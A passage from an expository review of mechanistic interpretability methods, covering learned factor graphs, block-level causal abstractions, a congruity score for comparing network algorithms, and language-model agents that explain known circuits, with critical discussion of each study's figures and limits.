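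Saulus and colleagues first tested this on artificial systems of 16 to 128 variables with 3 to 8 factors, all built to have anchors. For each setting they generated five systems, trained at least 60 models on each, and kept the one that best predicted validation data. They then paired the learned factors with the true ones and averaged the absolute correlations. The average was 0.83 across 13 settings in which at least one of the two steps (from units to factors and back) was linear. It fell to 0.63 when both steps were nonlinear.

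The score of 0.83 is less impressive than it looks, because random mixtures of the true factors still score between 0.64 and 0.70. Among the settings for which the team reports this comparison, the learned factors clearly beat the mixture in the best one (0.93 against 0.69) but only narrowly in the worst (0.73 against 0.68).

The team then trained five networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. Each had three hidden layers of 32 units and reached almost perfect accuracy. For each network, the team recorded all 96 units in 200,000 ordinary runs and in 48,000 runs with one unit clamped to a value taken from another input. They trained their model on most of these runs, mainly with three factors.

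To interpret the factors, they listed quantities a person might use for this task, added some irrelevant ones as controls, and looked for the factor most closely related to each. The table gives averages over the five networks. The second measure also detects nonlinear relations.

| Quantity | Best correlation with a factor | Best dependence of any form |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
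| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

One factor clearly tracks whether the number is even, but the evidence for the rest is much weaker. Being even correlates with being divisible by 6 at 0.45, so the 0.37 may largely reflect the same factor. The digit sum scores barely better than divisibility by 5. A network that answers almost perfectly must separate the even multiples of 3 from other even numbers, yet the factors capture little of that distinction.

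(The team's summary figure for the expected quantities is 0.72, against 0.07 for the controls. The four values in the last column add up to only 1.90, so three factors paired with three different quantities could average at most 0.63. The summary must rest on fewer factors or a different pairing.)

These networks are also a difficult case for the theory. Every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so the literal connection matrix has rank 2 and its factors are the two steps between layers. More specific factors can appear only if training ignores most of the connections. The limit Saulus and colleagues describe allows about 57 links between the units and three factors, fewer than one per unit. Their uniqueness result also assumes that the measured variables have no unmeasured common causes, but the input digits affect many first-layer units and are not among the 96 variables.

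Saulus and colleagues acknowledge that a weak match could mean that the network uses a different strategy, perhaps a shortcut that works only up to one million. They did not test whether changing a learned factor changes the network's answer. They therefore still use a list of expected quantities, but at the end of the analysis instead of the start, and they test it less strictly than DAS does.

### When a learned group keeps its meaning

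Many methods return groups of coordinates, called blocks, without fixing the axes inside each block, so two training runs can find the same block but describe it in different coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) works out which of these differences are harmless when each block represents one concept.

They proved that recoding each block invertibly and then reordering the coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on the blocks, as long as the researcher keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Every other invertible change breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others.

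Suppose two bits, x1 and x2, each represent a concept. We replace them with y1, which is 1 if the two bits differ, and y2 = x2. Setting x1 to 0 now means copying y2 into y1, so the value to write depends on the input and is no longer a fixed setting of one block. The equality circuit with B1 and B2 and the one with D1 and D2 differ by essentially the same recoding. Learning one pair of variables is therefore not equivalent to learning the other, even though each pair determines the other.

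In practice, researchers should name and change whole blocks without attaching meaning to individual coordinates within them. Zaghw and colleagues illustrated this with ten autoencoders, networks that compress data and rebuild it, trained on artificial data with two known concepts. They dropped six that rebuilt the data too poorly. In the other four, edits copied from a separate reference model changed the intended concept with an error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary rebuilding. The team used labelled examples to match blocks to concepts. Their theorem takes the blocks, the concepts and the abstraction as given, so it protects a correct interpretation only after someone has found one.

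### Comparing networks without writing the algorithm down

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know whether two networks use the same algorithm, for example to study a small model in place of a large one. Sun and Toneva developed a test for this that doesn't require a description of the algorithm:

1. In each network, find components that don't affect the behaviour, and alter them to make variants that should still run the same algorithm.
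2. Measure how well a linear map can convert the hidden states of one network into those of another.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.
4. Repeat this n times and count the number of cases, s, in which the network's own variant is at least as close.

The score, called congruity, is 1 − |s/n − 1|. Each round has two comparisons, so if each network is closer to its own variant half the time, s/n is 1 and congruity is 1. If its own variant is always closer, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

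They tested this on networks that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each, with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. So the method can compare networks without an explicit algorithm, at least when the networks were built to implement known algorithms.

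On indirect object identification, average congruity was at least 0.73 within each of the two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, and 0.13 between them. These scores fit earlier circuit analyses, which found that each family consistently uses its own circuit. But the families also differ in training data and architecture, so this comparison cannot show that different algorithms caused the low score between them.

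The method requires someone to identify the unimportant components first, and for the language models Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits. The choice of what to alter also determines how fine a difference between algorithms the score can detect. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that showing two networks are equivalent doesn't show what either of them computes.

### Language models that propose and test explanations

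Language models can take over some of the interpretation. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues gave agents 84 small transformers with known circuits, 163 components in all. The agents worked on one component at a time and made a new proposal whenever a test refuted the last one.

The best agent chose the correct role, out of five broad ones, for 79% of the components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. The best result for describing the overall task was 83%, but the agents also saw example inputs and outputs, so they might have guessed the task without looking inside the network. The quality of the component descriptions is more informative, and it reached only 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

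In the study's analysis of failures, the stronger models usually made proposals that fitted their observations, then went wrong because their test plans were incomplete or their code was faulty. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models would probably do better. On a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, Claude explained eight of ten components correctly, though it may have memorized some of the answers from the literature.

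The agents received the circuit in advance, so they didn't have to find it. People also wrote the programs from which the 84 transformers were made. The benchmark therefore can't show whether an agent would recognise an algorithm that no person would think of writing.

### What takes the place of the list

Methods that start from the network rely on a guess about how networks are organised instead of a guess about the task. For transcoders, the assumption is that few features are active at once. For factor graphs, it is low rank and anchors, and for congruity, as Sun and Toneva measure it, it is that a linear map can reveal the relevant similarity. This helps with tasks that nobody understands, because a researcher can make such assumptions without knowing how to solve the task.

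Wrong assumptions of this kind are harder to notice, though, than a wrong candidate, which often gets a low IIA. A method set to find three factors returns three even if the network has five or none, and the memorising transcoder predicted its training data well. Researchers can check, for example, whether the factors stay the same when they retrain the model or look for one more factor, but stability alone doesn't show that the network uses those factors.

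Researchers must also still name what the method finds, unless they only want prediction or control. They usually draw these names from the same human ideas they use to propose candidate algorithms. But they now have something specific to explain, and if they can't name a factor, they can see that part of the analysis is unsolved. If they only test a list of proposed algorithms, nothing shows them when one is missing from the list.

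After naming the factors, the researcher can write them up as a candidate algorithm and test it with interchange interventions. For divisibility by 6, the candidate would have one variable for "even" and one for "multiple of 3". With 9 as the base and 4 as the source, the network should answer "no" to both numbers, but "yes" when the base's value for "even" is replaced with the source's.
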